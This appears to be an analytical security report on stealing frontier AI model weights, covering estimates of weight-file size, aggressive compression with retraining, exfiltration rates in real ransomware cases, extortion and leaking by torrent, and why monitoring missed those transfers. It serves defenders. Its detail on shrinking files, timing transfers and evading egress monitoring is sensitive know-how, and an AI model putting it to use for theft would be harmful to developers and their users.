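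Erdil's main explanation was that once millions of people were using the models, it paid to spend more on training a smaller model that was cheaper to run. This trend toward smaller models made Greenblatt less confident that size would help defenders. But Erdil did not expect it to last, and gave an 80 percent chance that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4.

File size is hard to infer from a model's speed and price, because in a mixture-of-experts model both depend heavily on the active parameters. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, tried to estimate the total number of parameters a different way.

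#### Li's estimate from obscure facts

A model can calculate a sum, but to recall the year a minor university opened, it must have stored that fact in its weights. Li cites research estimating that language models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A model that knows more obscure facts should therefore have more parameters.

Li wrote a test of 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity. An easier question asks for the capital of Portugal, and a harder one asks for the year the National Pingtung University of Education was founded. Many of the hardest ask for a little-known computer scientist's research field and an example of that person's work.

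He gave the test to open models whose sizes are public and fitted a line to the results:

*accuracy = a × log₁₀(parameters) + b*

In the current version of the study, which uses 93 open models, accuracy rises by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Li estimates a closed model's size by measuring its accuracy and finding the matching number of parameters on the trend line. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the scores better than active parameters, so the method is more relevant to file size than to speed or price.

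The first version of the study estimated that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026, has 9.7 trillion parameters. Its weights would then take up 4.9 TB at 4 bits per parameter and 19.4 TB at 16 bits, several times more than those of any model in the table above.

#### The re-analysis

Benjamin and Lawrence, two critics who reran Li's code, found that this number depended heavily on how he scored the answers. In the first version, Li deducted a point for each wrong answer. Small models guess a lot, so their scores on the harder levels fell below zero. Li's code raised those negative scores to zero, although the study's text described the opposite.

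The change helped small models much more than large ones. It raised the average score of models with fewer than 1 billion parameters from about −0.39 to about 0.05, while the largest open models moved only from 0.51 to 0.57. Accuracy therefore seemed to rise more slowly with size than it really did. Extending such a shallow line to a score as high as GPT-5.5's gives a very large number of parameters.

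Benjamin and Lawrence also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Many involved a researcher who shares a name with another. Correcting both problems lowered the GPT-5.5 estimate to about 1.5 trillion parameters, or 0.75 TB at 4 bits and 3 TB at 16 bits.

They regard the sixfold drop as evidence that the method is too sensitive to such choices to give a reliable figure for closed models. They did not offer 1.5 trillion as the true size, and they remain quite uncertain about GPT-5.5. They still think the underlying idea is sound, because knowledge of obscure facts rose steadily with size among open models in their checks.

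#### The current ranges

Li's current version drops the penalty for wrong answers and removes 89 faulty questions. It reports wide ranges, each meant to contain the true value nine times out of ten:

| Estimate | Parameters | Size at 4 bits | Size at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Li's first version | 9.7 trillion | 4.9 TB | 19.4 TB |
| GPT-5.5, Benjamin and Lawrence | 1.5 trillion | 0.75 TB | 3 TB |
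| GPT-5.5, Li's current version | 4.7 trillion (1.5 to 15.1) | 2.4 TB (0.75 to 7.6) | 9.4 TB (3 to 30) |
| Claude Fable 5, Li's current version | 3.5 trillion (1.1 to 11.2) | 1.8 TB (0.55 to 5.6) | 7 TB (2.2 to 22) |

The current version's range for GPT-5.5 runs from the critics' figure to well above Li's original one, so it does not settle the dispute. Li says the results are good for orders of magnitude and rankings, but not for precise counts.

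Even these ranges may be too narrow for the biggest models. Li notes that his estimates above about 1 trillion parameters rest on only two open models. The larger, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, so any estimate above that is an extrapolation. Kimi K3 came out after he collected his results, and it would make a good test because its size is known.

The method also underestimates a model's size when the model declines to answer questions. Li's estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus, measured without extra reasoning time, fall from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. He doesn't believe the models shrank that much. The later versions refuse more questions, which lowers their scores, so he treats such estimates as minimums.

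The method has done reasonably well on models of known size. When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72 percent of the predictions were within a factor of two. But it estimated a 70-billion-parameter Nvidia model at about 490 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at about 18 billion.

#### What training compute reveals about file size

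The computing power used to train a model is related to the size of its weight file. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026 that public estimates of this computing power have typically been too high for Claude models. Most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

Lower training compute does not necessarily mean that the models are smaller than people think. Erdil explains that training compute is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters multiplied by the amount of training text, so lower compute could come from a smaller model or from less text. Compute also depends on the number of active parameters, while file size depends on the total number.

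The constraint is weak, as a calculation with Kimi K3's dimensions shows. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). With 104 billion active parameters and an assumed 30 trillion tokens, training takes about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of Kaplan's threshold. A company could therefore train a model with a 1.56 TB weight file and stay well below the threshold. Kaplan's remark is a reason to be careful with outside estimates, but it doesn't rule out any of the sizes in the table above.

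### How far a weight file can shrink

File size also depends on the number of bits used to store each weight, which a thief may be able to reduce by rounding the weights more coarsely. Too much rounding would degrade the model until it was no longer worth stealing.

#### Low-bit versions of Kimi K3

People who run open models have legitimate reasons to shrink them, mainly to fit them on cheaper hardware. In August 2026, the volunteer group QuantTrio published *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a version of K3 that stores the experts at an average of about 2.5 bits and most other parts at 16 bits. At 0.97 TB (899 GiB), it is 38 percent smaller than Moonshot's file.

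A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.13 TB of fast memory, which is too little for the original K3 but enough for this smaller version. QuantTrio reports that the smaller version loads and generates text on such a server.

It is unclear how much quality the rounded version loses. QuantTrio published no test scores and advises users to run their own tests. It did measure how far the rounded weights differ from the originals. The typical error was about 4 percent of the typical size of a weight at 4 bits, 18 percent at 3 bits and 45 percent at 2 bits. Almost two thirds of the layers with experts use the 2-bit setting. These errors do not translate directly into worse answers, because a model can tolerate errors in some weights much better than in others.

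The fixed parts also limit the savings. About 50 billion parameters at 16 bits take up 0.1 TB, however coarsely someone rounds the experts.

#### Compression followed by retraining

Published low-bit models have to work immediately and run fast, but a thief could accept a file that is useless until further training repairs it. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (January 2026), Brown, Rivera and colleagues tested how much smaller a file could get if it could be repaired this way.

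The paper's best-supported result concerns Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters. After being reduced to 1.15 bits per parameter and retrained, the model scored 54.9 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, against 56.5 percent for the original. The paper describes this as sixteenfold compression, though going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to fourteenfold.

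Brown and colleagues gave the same retraining to a model with random weights, and it scored 25.6 percent, about what guessing would produce on questions with four options. The retraining therefore did not simply teach the material again, and the compressed file must have preserved most of the original model's knowledge.

Other results in the same paper are less favourable to a thief:

| Model | Bits per parameter | MMLU score after retraining | Original score |
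|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 55.5 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 54.9 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 48.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 65.5 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 61.2 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 48.5 | 70.5 |

The 7-billion-parameter model lost 5 points even at 3 bits per weight, and 22 points at 1.5 bits. Brown and colleagues retrained it on only a twentieth as much text as the smaller one, so these losses don't show that larger models are harder to compress. More retraining might have closed the gap. They also found some signs that larger models compress better, since the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model stayed close to the originals at a tenth of a bit each. But they did not run full evaluations of that model, so the paper's largest compression figures, of a hundredfold or more, are based on the similarity of the weights and not on test scores.

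The exam also understates the damage. At 1.15 bits, the small model lost only 1.6 points on MMLU, but it became clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. Its prediction error rose from 3.28 to 3.69, meaning it gave the correct next word about a third less probability on average. A multiple-choice exam also doesn't test the long tasks that justify a frontier model's price, such as hours of programming, where small mistakes can add up.

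The research on storage capacity that Li relies on also suggests that if a fully trained model holds 2 or more bits of factual knowledge per parameter, a file with about 1 bit per parameter cannot hold all of it. Retraining on public text may restore the model's fluency, but it will not restore every rare fact or skills that came from the developer's private training data.

#### What this means for a large model

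Most of the fourteenfold reduction comes from starting at 16 bits per weight, and Kimi K3 is already at about 4. Storing all of it at 1.15 bits, if that were possible, would shrink the file to 0.4 TB, roughly a quarter of its published size. Nobody has shown that a model this large would still be useful after that much compression, and a model trained with 4-bit rounding may tolerate further compression less well.

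Repairing a model of K3's size would also take much more work than repairing one with 1.5 billion parameters. With the checkpoint arrangement described above, the data structures needed for training would alone take up about 34 TB, enough to fill the memory of some 240 H200 chips, whereas running the low-bit version takes eight. More economical retraining methods exist, but they still require suitable text, specialist staff and a supplier willing to rent out that much hardware. An extortion group that lives on ransoms may have none of these. It could sell the damaged file to a buyer who does, though the buyer couldn't know in advance how well the repair would work.

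A thief would also have to compress the file on the victim's computers before sending it. Brown and colleagues left this computing work out of their calculations and acknowledge that a defender might notice it. Compression helps the thief most where the outgoing connection is capped.

### Weight files beside the largest thefts

Most plausible sizes for a weight file are in or near the range from the 1.4 TB stolen from the unnamed American company to the roughly 5.7 TB stolen from the Berlin ministries.

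| File | Size | Multiple of the 1.4 TB theft | Multiple of the Berlin theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 at 1.15 bits (hypothetical) | 0.4 TB | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| Kimi K3, QuantTrio's low-bit version | 0.97 TB | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Kimi K3 as published | 1.56 TB | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Kimi K3 at 16 bits | 5.6 TB | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 at 4 bits, Li's current range | 0.75 to 7.6 TB | 0.5 to 5 | 0.1 to 1.3 |
| GPT-5.5 at 16 bits, Li's current range | 3 to 30 TB | 2 to 22 | 0.5 to 5 |
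| Training checkpoint for a model of K3's size | 34 TB | 24 | 6 |

The published weight files of Kimi K3, an open model, are only slightly larger than the data criminals took from the American company, and little more than a quarter the size of what they took from Berlin.

The size of a closed model's weight file depends as much on its precision as on its number of parameters, and developers do not usually disclose either. Brown and colleagues cite RAND's observation that companies commonly serve models at a half or a quarter of their original size, which would mean 8 or 4 bits. If OpenAI serves GPT-5.5 at 4 bits, the Berlin theft was larger than the model's weight file for most of Li's range. If it uses 16 bits and the model is near the top of that range, the file is about five times larger than anything criminals are reliably known to have taken from one victim.

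## How long a stolen copy takes to transfer

The minimum transfer time depends on the size of the file and the speed of the connection:

*time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ rate in bits per second*

Kimi K3's published weight file is 1.56 TB, or 12.48 trillion bits. Sending it at 1 gigabit per second takes about three and a half hours.

| Rate | 1.56 TB (Kimi K3) | 10 TB (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
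| 10 megabits per second | 14 days | 93 days |
| 100 megabits per second | 35 hours | 9 days |
| 1 gigabit per second | 3.5 hours | 22 hours |
| 10 gigabits per second | 21 minutes | 2.2 hours |

The 10 TB file is close to the size of GPT-5.5 at 16 bits under Li's central estimate. Transfer time is proportional to file size, so compressing a file by 38 percent, as QuantTrio did with K3, cuts the transfer time by 38 percent.

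The slowest link between the weights and the thief's storage limits the transfer speed. A data centre's connection may be far faster than anything in the table, in which case the limit could be the thief's server or a cap the developer set on purpose. Real transfers take somewhat longer than the formula predicts, because other traffic shares the line and every packet carries some addressing data.

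These rates differ by a factor of a thousand, so it helps to know what criminals have managed in practice.

### The rate in the Change Healthcare theft

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, processes about half of all medical claims in the United States. In February 2024, attackers working with the ransomware service BlackCat (ALPHV) copied its data and then encrypted its systems.

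UnitedHealth's chief executive told the Senate in *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024) that criminals used compromised credentials to enter Change Healthcare's systems on 12 February and deployed the ransomware nine days later. Change Healthcare's *HIPAA Website Substitute Notice* (2024) dates the copying to between 17 and 20 February. The 17th was the Saturday of a long holiday weekend.

Nobody has confirmed how much data was stolen from Change Healthcare. The company's notice mentions only a "substantial quantity of data", and BenefitsPRO (2024) reported that UnitedHealth did not say how much the attackers took. The US health department's figures are for the number of people affected, not the amount of data. The Nebraska Attorney General's *Complaint* (2024) cites about 100 million notices sent by October 2024, and the number of people affected later rose to about 190 million.

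The only remaining figures are the criminals' own claims. BlackCat claimed to have stolen 6 TB, according to Telecare Aware's *BlackCat is back, claims theft of 6TB of Change Healthcare data*. In April a second group, RansomHub, claimed to hold "over 4 TB of highly selective data" from the same theft. The blogger Dissent (2024) notes in *Data allegedly from Change Healthcare ransomware attack raises more questions than answers* that the attacker who claimed to have copied the data also put it at 4 TB. That person was in a better position to know than BlackCat but had just as much reason to exaggerate. For 190 million people, these totals come to between 20,000 and 32,000 bytes per person, which is plausible for insurance claims.

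If 6 TB left over four full days, the average rate was about 140 megabits per second, and a 1.56 TB copy would have taken about 25 hours. If 4 TB left in the same period, the rate was about 93 megabits per second, and the copy would have taken about 37 hours.

The estimated transfer rate depends as much on the length of the copying period as on the volume. Copying that began late on the 17th and ended early on the 20th would have lasted little more than 48 hours, which doubles the rate. The Berlin theft is a useful check because there is better evidence for its volume. Officials gave dates that allow at most six days for copying a reported 5.7 TB.

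| Theft and assumptions | Average rate | Time for 1.56 TB | Time for 10 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Healthcare, 6 TB in 96 hours | 139 megabits per second | 25 hours | 6.7 days |
| Change Healthcare, 4 TB in 96 hours | 93 megabits per second | 37 hours | 10 days |
| Change Healthcare, 6 TB in 48 hours | 278 megabits per second | 12 hours | 3.3 days |
| Change Healthcare, 4 TB in 48 hours | 185 megabits per second | 19 hours | 5 days |
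| Berlin, 5.7 TB in 144 hours | 88 megabits per second | 39 hours | 10.5 days |

All of these rates could be too high if the data was compressed before transfer. UnitedHealth's written answers to the Senate, *Responses to Questions for the Record for Andrew Witty*, describe a stolen dataset with many layers of zipped files. If the 6 TB was the unpacked size and only 2 TB crossed the network, the average rate was 46 megabits per second. At that rate, a 1.56 TB weight file, which compresses poorly, would have taken about 75 hours.

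These figures are averages over the whole period, including any hours when the thieves were not copying anything, so their connection may have been much faster while in use. The thieves also had no obvious need to hurry, since Change Healthcare discovered the attack only when the ransomware ran on 21 February. Criminals have probably sustained this pace for days, and a thief with a better connection could exceed it.

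### How quickly intruders reach the data

Before a transfer begins, intruders must get from their point of entry to the files they want. Companies that investigate break-ins measure how long this takes among their own clients, so their results depend partly on who those clients are.

Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) covers more than 750 major incidents at large organisations in over 50 countries. In the fastest cases, attackers went from entry to exfiltration in 72 minutes. According to SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate*, this figure is for the fastest quarter of intrusions, and the equivalent a year earlier was 285 minutes.

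*Nowhere, man* (2026), a report by the security company Sophos, analyses 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025, 84 percent of them at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. Exfiltration came about 79 hours after the start of the attack. Sophos (2025) had reported a median of 73 hours the year before, for a slightly different mix of attacks, so its cases show no sign that attackers are getting faster.

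The two sets of results are compatible, because one describes the fastest quarter of attacks and the other a typical attack. But the companies disagree about the role of AI. Palo Alto Networks attributes much of the acceleration to it, while Sophos could verify only one use of generative AI by an attacker in its cases, a deepfake video that the victim promptly reported.

AI that helps intruders find their way around a network does not make the connection faster. Going from 285 minutes to 72 saves an attacker about three and a half hours, which is also how long it takes to send 1.56 TB at 1 gigabit per second. As intruders get quicker at the earlier steps, the transfer takes up a larger share of the total time needed to steal a very large file.

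Neither company's figure shows how long the copying itself took. Adding the two stages gives a rough total:

- An intruder who matched the 72 minutes and then had a full gigabit per second could have 1.56 TB in under five hours.
- One who took Sophos's 79 hours and then copied at Change Healthcare's estimated 139 megabits per second would need a little over four days.

At Change Healthcare, the attackers began copying data five days after they got in. None of these clients is known to be a frontier AI developer, and attackers should take longer to reach an AI developer's weights if those weights are better protected than an ordinary company's files.

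The median time before access brokers hand a network over to the group that carries out the theft fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). The brokers now often install the other group's tools during the initial break-in.

Sophos also found that 79 percent of exfiltration took place outside business hours, which it defines as 8am to 6pm from Monday to Friday. Those hours make up only 50 of the 168 in a week, so about 70 percent of thefts would fall outside them even if thieves chose their times at random.

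A weekend, from 6pm on Friday to 8am on Monday, lasts 62 hours, which is long enough to send 1.56 TB at 56 megabits per second. Sending 10 TB in that time requires about 360 megabits per second, faster than any of the estimated rates for Change Healthcare or Berlin. Sending the 1.56 TB file in a single 14-hour night requires about 250 megabits per second.

### What an interrupted transfer is worth

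A tenth of a weight file is close to useless to a thief, unlike a tenth of a customer database, which can still be sold. A language model processes each word through its layers in order, and each layer needs the output of the one before it. A thief with only the first nine of Kimi K3's 93 layers, about a tenth of them, would get a long list of intermediate numbers instead of an answer.

A nearly complete copy is more useful to a thief than a small part of one, particularly if the model is a mixture-of-experts. K3 selects 16 experts in almost every layer, which adds up to nearly 1,500 selections for each word. If a copy lacked 1 percent of the experts and the model used them all about equally, around 15 of those selections would fall on missing experts. Software could substitute others, and the model might still write passable text. With 90 percent missing, more than 1,300 selections would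 fail. Which part is missing also matters, because losing even a small piece of the layers that every word passes through could ruin the output.

A partial copy of the weights is almost useless as a model until the transfer is nearly complete, so even a late interruption can help the defender. Stopping a theft of customer records at 90 percent protects only a tenth of the records, while stopping a theft of weights at the same point might keep the thieves from getting a working model.

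Interrupting a transfer protects the file only if the thief can't come back for the rest. A thief who has the first 90 percent of K3's file needs another 0.16 TB, which would take about two and a half hours at 139 megabits per second. A thief can also copy the file in pieces over many short sessions.

The stolen pieces must all come from the same version of the model. If the developer replaces the weights during the transfer, the old and new pieces may not work together. The thief could still finish the copy if the old version remained somewhere on the network. At 10 megabits per second, a 10 TB file takes 93 days to transfer, and Moonshot released K3's successor about 100 days after K3. A theft at that speed could therefore finish shortly before the model was out of date, though an older model can still be worth having.

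### Whether extortion needs a complete copy

An extortion group needs the victim to believe its threat, which is easier than copying the whole file. In the Change Healthcare case, a few megabytes of samples supported a claim to have stolen 4 TB. Witty told senators that the company had found only 22 published screenshots, which stayed on the dark web for about a week. RansomHub had also given some files to WIRED, whose reporters found them credible.

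A victim may also pay before it knows exactly what it has lost. According to the Nebraska Attorney General, UnitedHealth paid about $22 million on or about 3 March 2024. Change Healthcare wrote that on 7 March it confirmed the theft of a substantial quantity of data, and that on 13 March it obtained a copy safe to examine.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Nebraska later alleged that the company had detailed information about the breach by 3 March. In its *Order on Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the District Court of Lancaster County, Nebraska, accepted that allegation as true only to decide whether the case could proceed. BlackCat had also locked Change Healthcare's systems, which gave the company a separate reason to pay.

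A thief with part of a weight file could easily prove access by giving the developer a small sample to compare with its own copy. As with the petabyte claims, a match would not show how much the thief had copied. A developer with complete records of its outbound traffic could work that out, but many victims have no such records, and a thief with a tenth of a file could bluff them by claiming to have all of it. Sophos confirmed data theft in 50 percent of its ransomware cases. In another 4 percent it suspected theft but could not confirm it, often because firewall logs were missing.

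If the developer refused to pay, a thief who was bluffing with a partial copy would have little left to threaten it with. Publishing a tenth of the weights would embarrass the company and might alarm its customers, but it would not give anyone the model. Bill Siegel, Coveware's chief executive, doubted that the threat of embarrassment works. He estimated in TechTarget's *Clop's MoveIt Transfer attacks lead to mixed results* that "very few, if any" of Clop's MOVEit victims had paid, partly because bad publicity was their only real worry. A thief might do better by also threatening to publish source code or users' conversations, which are harmful to release even in small amounts.

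An extortion group can succeed with a partial copy, but it needs a complete or nearly complete one to credibly threaten to release a working model. Selling the model is harder still, because a buyer can ask to see it run.

A developer has little reason to pay an extortionist to delete a complete copy of its weights unless it trusts the extortionist to do so. KrebsOnSecurity (2024) reported that after the Change Healthcare ransom, BlackCat's partner said BlackCat had kept the whole payment and that the partner still had the data. RansomHub then tried to extort the company again over what appeared to be the same files. A developer would have to expect the same with its weights, which keep their full value however many times someone copies them.

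### Storing and publishing several terabytes

Storing one stolen model is cheap. At an assumed $25 per terabyte per month, renting space for 1.56 TB costs about $39 a month, and 10 TB costs $250. One large hard drive can hold either amount. For comparison, KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) puts the median ransom demand in 2025 at $1.5 million.

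Europol's point that storage is expensive applies to groups that keep data from hundreds of victims. During the MOVEit campaign, Mike Stokkel of the security company Fox-IT told TechTarget that Clop might have petabytes to go through if it had emptied all of the roughly 2,500 vulnerable servers. At the same assumed price, each petabyte would cost $25,000 a month to store. Stokkel's estimate looks high, because even 2 petabytes would require an average of 800 GB per server, almost five times what Clop claimed to have taken from Maximus, one of the worst-hit victims.

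Labour may cost more than storage. Someone has to search stolen documents for the ones that will frighten the victim or interest a buyer. Change Healthcare faced a similar task when it tried to identify whose records had been stolen. The Nebraska Attorney General cites the company's account that more than 100 data scientists worked around the clock on the review. It was still unfinished in August 2024, five months after the company obtained the files. Someone who steals a weight file doesn't have to search it, because they already know what it is and its value lies in the whole file.

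Publishing a large file is harder than storing it. Ransomware groups usually put stolen data on sites that visitors reach through Tor, a network that hides a server's location by relaying traffic through several computers, which slows downloads. At an assumed 2 megabits per second, 1.56 TB would take 72 days to download, and few people would wait that long or keep a connection working throughout.

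Clop ran into this problem with the MOVEit data, and in August 2023 it began offering large leaks as torrents. People who download a torrent also pass pieces of the file to one another, so the publisher has to send each piece only once, and the download can get faster as more people join. A server that sends 100 megabits per second would take 29 days to send 20 people separate copies of K3's weight file. With a torrent and fast enough connections among the 20, all of them could have the file in not much more than the 35 hours that a single copy takes.

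Torrents also make a leak harder to undo. Police can seize a server that holds the only public copy, but once several people have the complete file, any of them can keep sharing it after the original server is gone.

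## Whether network monitoring notices the transfer in time

A transfer that takes a day or more gives the victim time to notice it. A partial copy of a weight file is also nearly useless, so monitoring can defeat a theft even at a late stage. Four things have to happen:

1. Network equipment records the traffic.
2. Software raises an alert about it.
3. A person reads the alert and recognises a theft.
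4. Someone cuts the connection before the copy is complete.

Software can take over the last two steps, but then a false alarm may interrupt legitimate work.

### What egress monitoring measures

For each connection, network equipment commonly records which machine sent the data, where the data went, when the connection opened and closed, and how many bytes it carried. Monitoring software compares these records with what is normal for that machine.

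The volume of outgoing data is the most useful signal for detecting the theft of something as large as a weight file. If a server normally sends 2 GB a day, 200 GB in one night is easy to spot. The same 200 GB would add only 1% to the traffic of a backup system that sends 20 TB a night, so it works best to compare each machine's traffic with its own normal level.

Even a small transfer can be noticeable because of its destination, for example when a server contacts an address that nothing else in the company has ever contacted. The destination is much less revealing if the thief uploads to a popular cloud storage service that employees also use. Timing is a weaker signal because, although Sophos found that most exfiltration happens outside business hours, companies tend to schedule backups then too.

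Some products inspect outgoing files for patterns such as credit card numbers. Encryption prevents this, and even an unencrypted weight file has no telltale words and looks much like any compressed or encrypted file. A developer can more easily monitor which accounts and programs open the weight files than recognise the weights as they leave the network.

### British Library: the internet provider had the record

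In October 2023, attackers using Rhysida's ransomware service copied about 600 GB of files from the British Library, the UK's national library. The library's *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024) dates the first sign of the attackers to 23:29 on 25 October.

The Library's monitoring system reacted within an hour, automatically blocking suspicious activity at 00:21. At 01:15 it alerted the IT security manager, who extended the block, scanned for vulnerabilities and watched the activity logs. The infrastructure team took over at 07:00, found nothing obviously malicious in the logs, reset the account's password and unblocked the account later that day. The Library now believes the intruders were exploring its network ahead of the main attack.

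Two nights later, at 1:30am on Saturday 28 October, 440 GB left the Library's network. Jisc, which provides the Library's internet connection and monitors traffic across its networks, identified the volume as unusually high only after the Library had told it about the attack. The Library found out about the attack at 7:35am, when a member of its technology team could not get into the network.

Jisc had recorded the traffic, but nobody received an alert about it in time. The British Library had modern monitoring tools, but they could not cover the whole network because of its old-fashioned layout. Rhysida's attackers also tend to delete logs to hide their activity. They could not easily delete Jisc's records, which is a good reason to keep a copy of traffic records outside the network they describe.

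Staff read the earlier alert within hours and acted on it, but they misjudged what it meant. The Library now recommends an in-depth security review after even the smallest sign of an intruder.

This timeline comes from the Library and its advisers. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), chose not to investigate further. In its *Statement on British Library's 2023 ransomware attack* (2025), the ICO cited its other priorities and praised the Library's openness.

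### Capita: 58 hours to act on an alert

Capita is a British outsourcing company with about 34,500 employees. In March 2023 thieves took about 975 GB from it, including records on more than 6.6 million people. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) fined Capita and its pensions subsidiary a total of £14 million and set out the attack almost hour by hour:

| Time in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March, 07:52 | An employee's device downloads a malicious file |
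| 22 March, 08:00 | Security software raises a high-priority alert |
| 22 March, 12:21 | The intruder logs in with a powerful administrator account |
| 24 March, 18:07 | Capita isolates the device |
| 28 March | Capita takes three more devices offline after suspicious activity |
| 29 March, 09:22 | Capita declares a major incident |
| 29 March, 17:26 | Copying begins, with less than 1 GB |
| 30 March | Larger transfers begin, eventually totalling about 973 GB |
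| 31 March, from 00:22 | The intruder deploys ransomware |

The first alert was hard to misread because it was in plain English, identified the device and included instructions for the analyst. Capita aimed to respond to 95 percent of such alerts within an hour, but from November 2022 to March 2023 it never managed more than 29 percent in a month. It often had only one analyst on duty, although the ICO considered three typical for a company of its size. At 200 alerts a day, an example the ICO uses, a lone analyst would have about seven minutes for each.

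Capita argued that it had been dealing with an unusual number of alerts. High-priority alerts in March were double the average for the previous six months, but Capita had missed its target by even more in December and January, when there were fewer such alerts.

Capita also told the ICO that its security software had stopped the malicious file automatically. The ICO found this inconsistent with Capita's earlier answers and noted that the file had still run long enough to install the intruder's tools. Someone had to isolate the device manually. The ICO concluded that a response within an hour, or even within four, would probably have prevented the theft.

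That conclusion concerns an alert about a malicious file. The ICO's timeline includes no alert about outbound traffic as the 973 GB left. By then Capita already knew it had an intruder. It had declared a major incident eight hours before the copying began and had called in forensic specialists, but it did not stop the transfer.

A company can know that an intruder is in its network without knowing which connection to cut. It can cut all of them, but for an outsourcing company that may mean halting its clients' services. An AI developer would face a similar choice if it could stop a theft only by taking its product offline.

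### Medibank: alerts in an inbox

The third case rests on allegations in a lawsuit. The Australian Information Commissioner's *Concise Statement* (2024), filed in the Federal Court of Australia, accuses the health insurer Medibank of failing to protect the data of about 9.7 million current and former customers. A class action over the same breach is heading for trial, according to Maguire's *Medibank data-breach trial in Australia set for October 2027* (2026).

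According to the regulator, a thief used a contractor's stolen password to enter Medibank's network in August 2022. Around 24 and 25 August, security software detected the thief's activity and sent alerts to the IT security team's email address, but neither Medibank nor its service provider handled them properly. The thief took roughly 520 GB from about 25 August to 13 October. The software kept sending alerts during that period, and they were not handled properly either.

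On 11 October Medibank's security team finally responded to a serious alert about changes to files that attackers use to exploit a known software flaw. It called in outside investigators, and five days later one of their analysts noticed that suspicious volumes of data had left the network. The Australian Information Commissioner says Medibank had not known until then that anyone had taken customer data. The thief contacted Medibank on 19 October.

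The analyst must have had some record of the transfers to find them, but Medibank seems to have lacked an alert based on that record. The regulator lists alerts for large or abnormal volumes of data leaving servers that connect to sensitive data among its reasonable precautions. It alleges that Medibank either did not adopt the listed measures or did not implement them properly.

Such an alert might still have missed much of the theft, because 520 GB spread evenly over seven weeks is less than 11 GB a day, which could be normal for a busy server. But the analyst described a series of suspicious volumes, so the thief probably copied the data in bursts, which would have been easier to notice.

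### The same thefts with a weight file

The dates in these documents give rough transfer rates, and therefore an idea of how long each group of thieves would have needed for Kimi K3's published weight file:

| Theft | Volume and period | Average rate | Time for 1.56 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Library | 440 GB in at most 6 hours | At least 160 megabits per second | Up to 22 hours |
| Capita | 973 GB in at most 24 hours | At least 90 megabits per second | Up to 38 hours |
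| Medibank | 520 GB in about 49 days | About 1 megabit per second | About 147 days |

The Library's rate is based on the assumption that the transfer began at 1.30am and ended before staff discovered the attack, and Capita's on the assumption that nearly all the data left on 30 March. Both rates are close to the estimates for Change Healthcare and Berlin.

At either of these faster rates, thieves could copy the weight file over a weekend. Capita's 58-hour response would have come too late even if the first alert had been about the transfer itself. At Medibank's average rate, copying it would take almost five months, longer than the gap between K3 and its successor.

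A thief who wants only the weights could also be harder to discover than the British Library attackers, who alerted staff by locking them out. Stealing weights without encrypting anything would not alert the victim this way. An extortionist would eventually make contact, but could wait until the copy was complete.

### How often victims catch a transfer

Few figures measure how often organisations interrupt a data theft during the transfer. Capita's response rates are unusually detailed, but they cover one company that a regulator fined for being slow. Security companies publish data on many more victims, but they sell detection and response services, so they benefit when other defences look weak.

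How long a victim has to stop a theft depends on how fast the intruder spreads, as well as on when the copying starts. In the cases in Sophos's 2026 report, exfiltration came roughly 79 hours after the start of the attack, but that figure alone doesn't show how long a victim has to respond. Capita isolated its first compromised device after 58 hours, about five days before the copying began, and still lost the data because the intruder had taken over an administrator account within hours and no longer needed that device.

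Some victims do not find the theft even when they look for it. In 2022 Australian Clinical Labs hired a consultancy to investigate an attack on its Medlab pathology business. Johnson Winter Slattery (2025), an Australian law firm, reports that the consultants found no exfiltration, dismissed the threat to leak data as a negotiating tactic, and ended their work on 1 March. On 16 June the attackers published 86 GB of Medlab's data about more than 223,000 people. The Federal Court of Australia later ordered the company to pay A$5.8 million for failings that included not notifying the regulator promptly.

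A weight file is about 18 times larger than the data stolen from Medlab, so transferring it should leave a clearer trace. But that helps only if the victim keeps the relevant records, such as the firewall logs that were missing in some of Sophos's cases.

These cases also make monitoring look worse than it is, because thefts it stops are less likely to become public. A company that blocks a transfer after 5 GB may have no legal duty to report it and has little reason to disclose the intrusion. Regulators rarely write long reports about thefts that were stopped. Even if monitoring stopped nine thefts out of ten, the public record could consist almost entirely of the ones it missed. The British Library, Capita and Medibank cases therefore show ways monitoring can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

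### Whether AI developers are better placed

An AI developer's inference servers should be easier to monitor than an ordinary office network because they only receive questions and send back answers, which are mostly small.

A server that generates 5,000 tokens per second at about 4 bytes each sends out 1.7 GB of text a day. K3's weight file is about 900 times that size, so a thief who copied it from that server in one day would increase the server's outbound traffic about 900-fold. Images, audio and video would raise the normal level, but a jump of that size should still be obvious.

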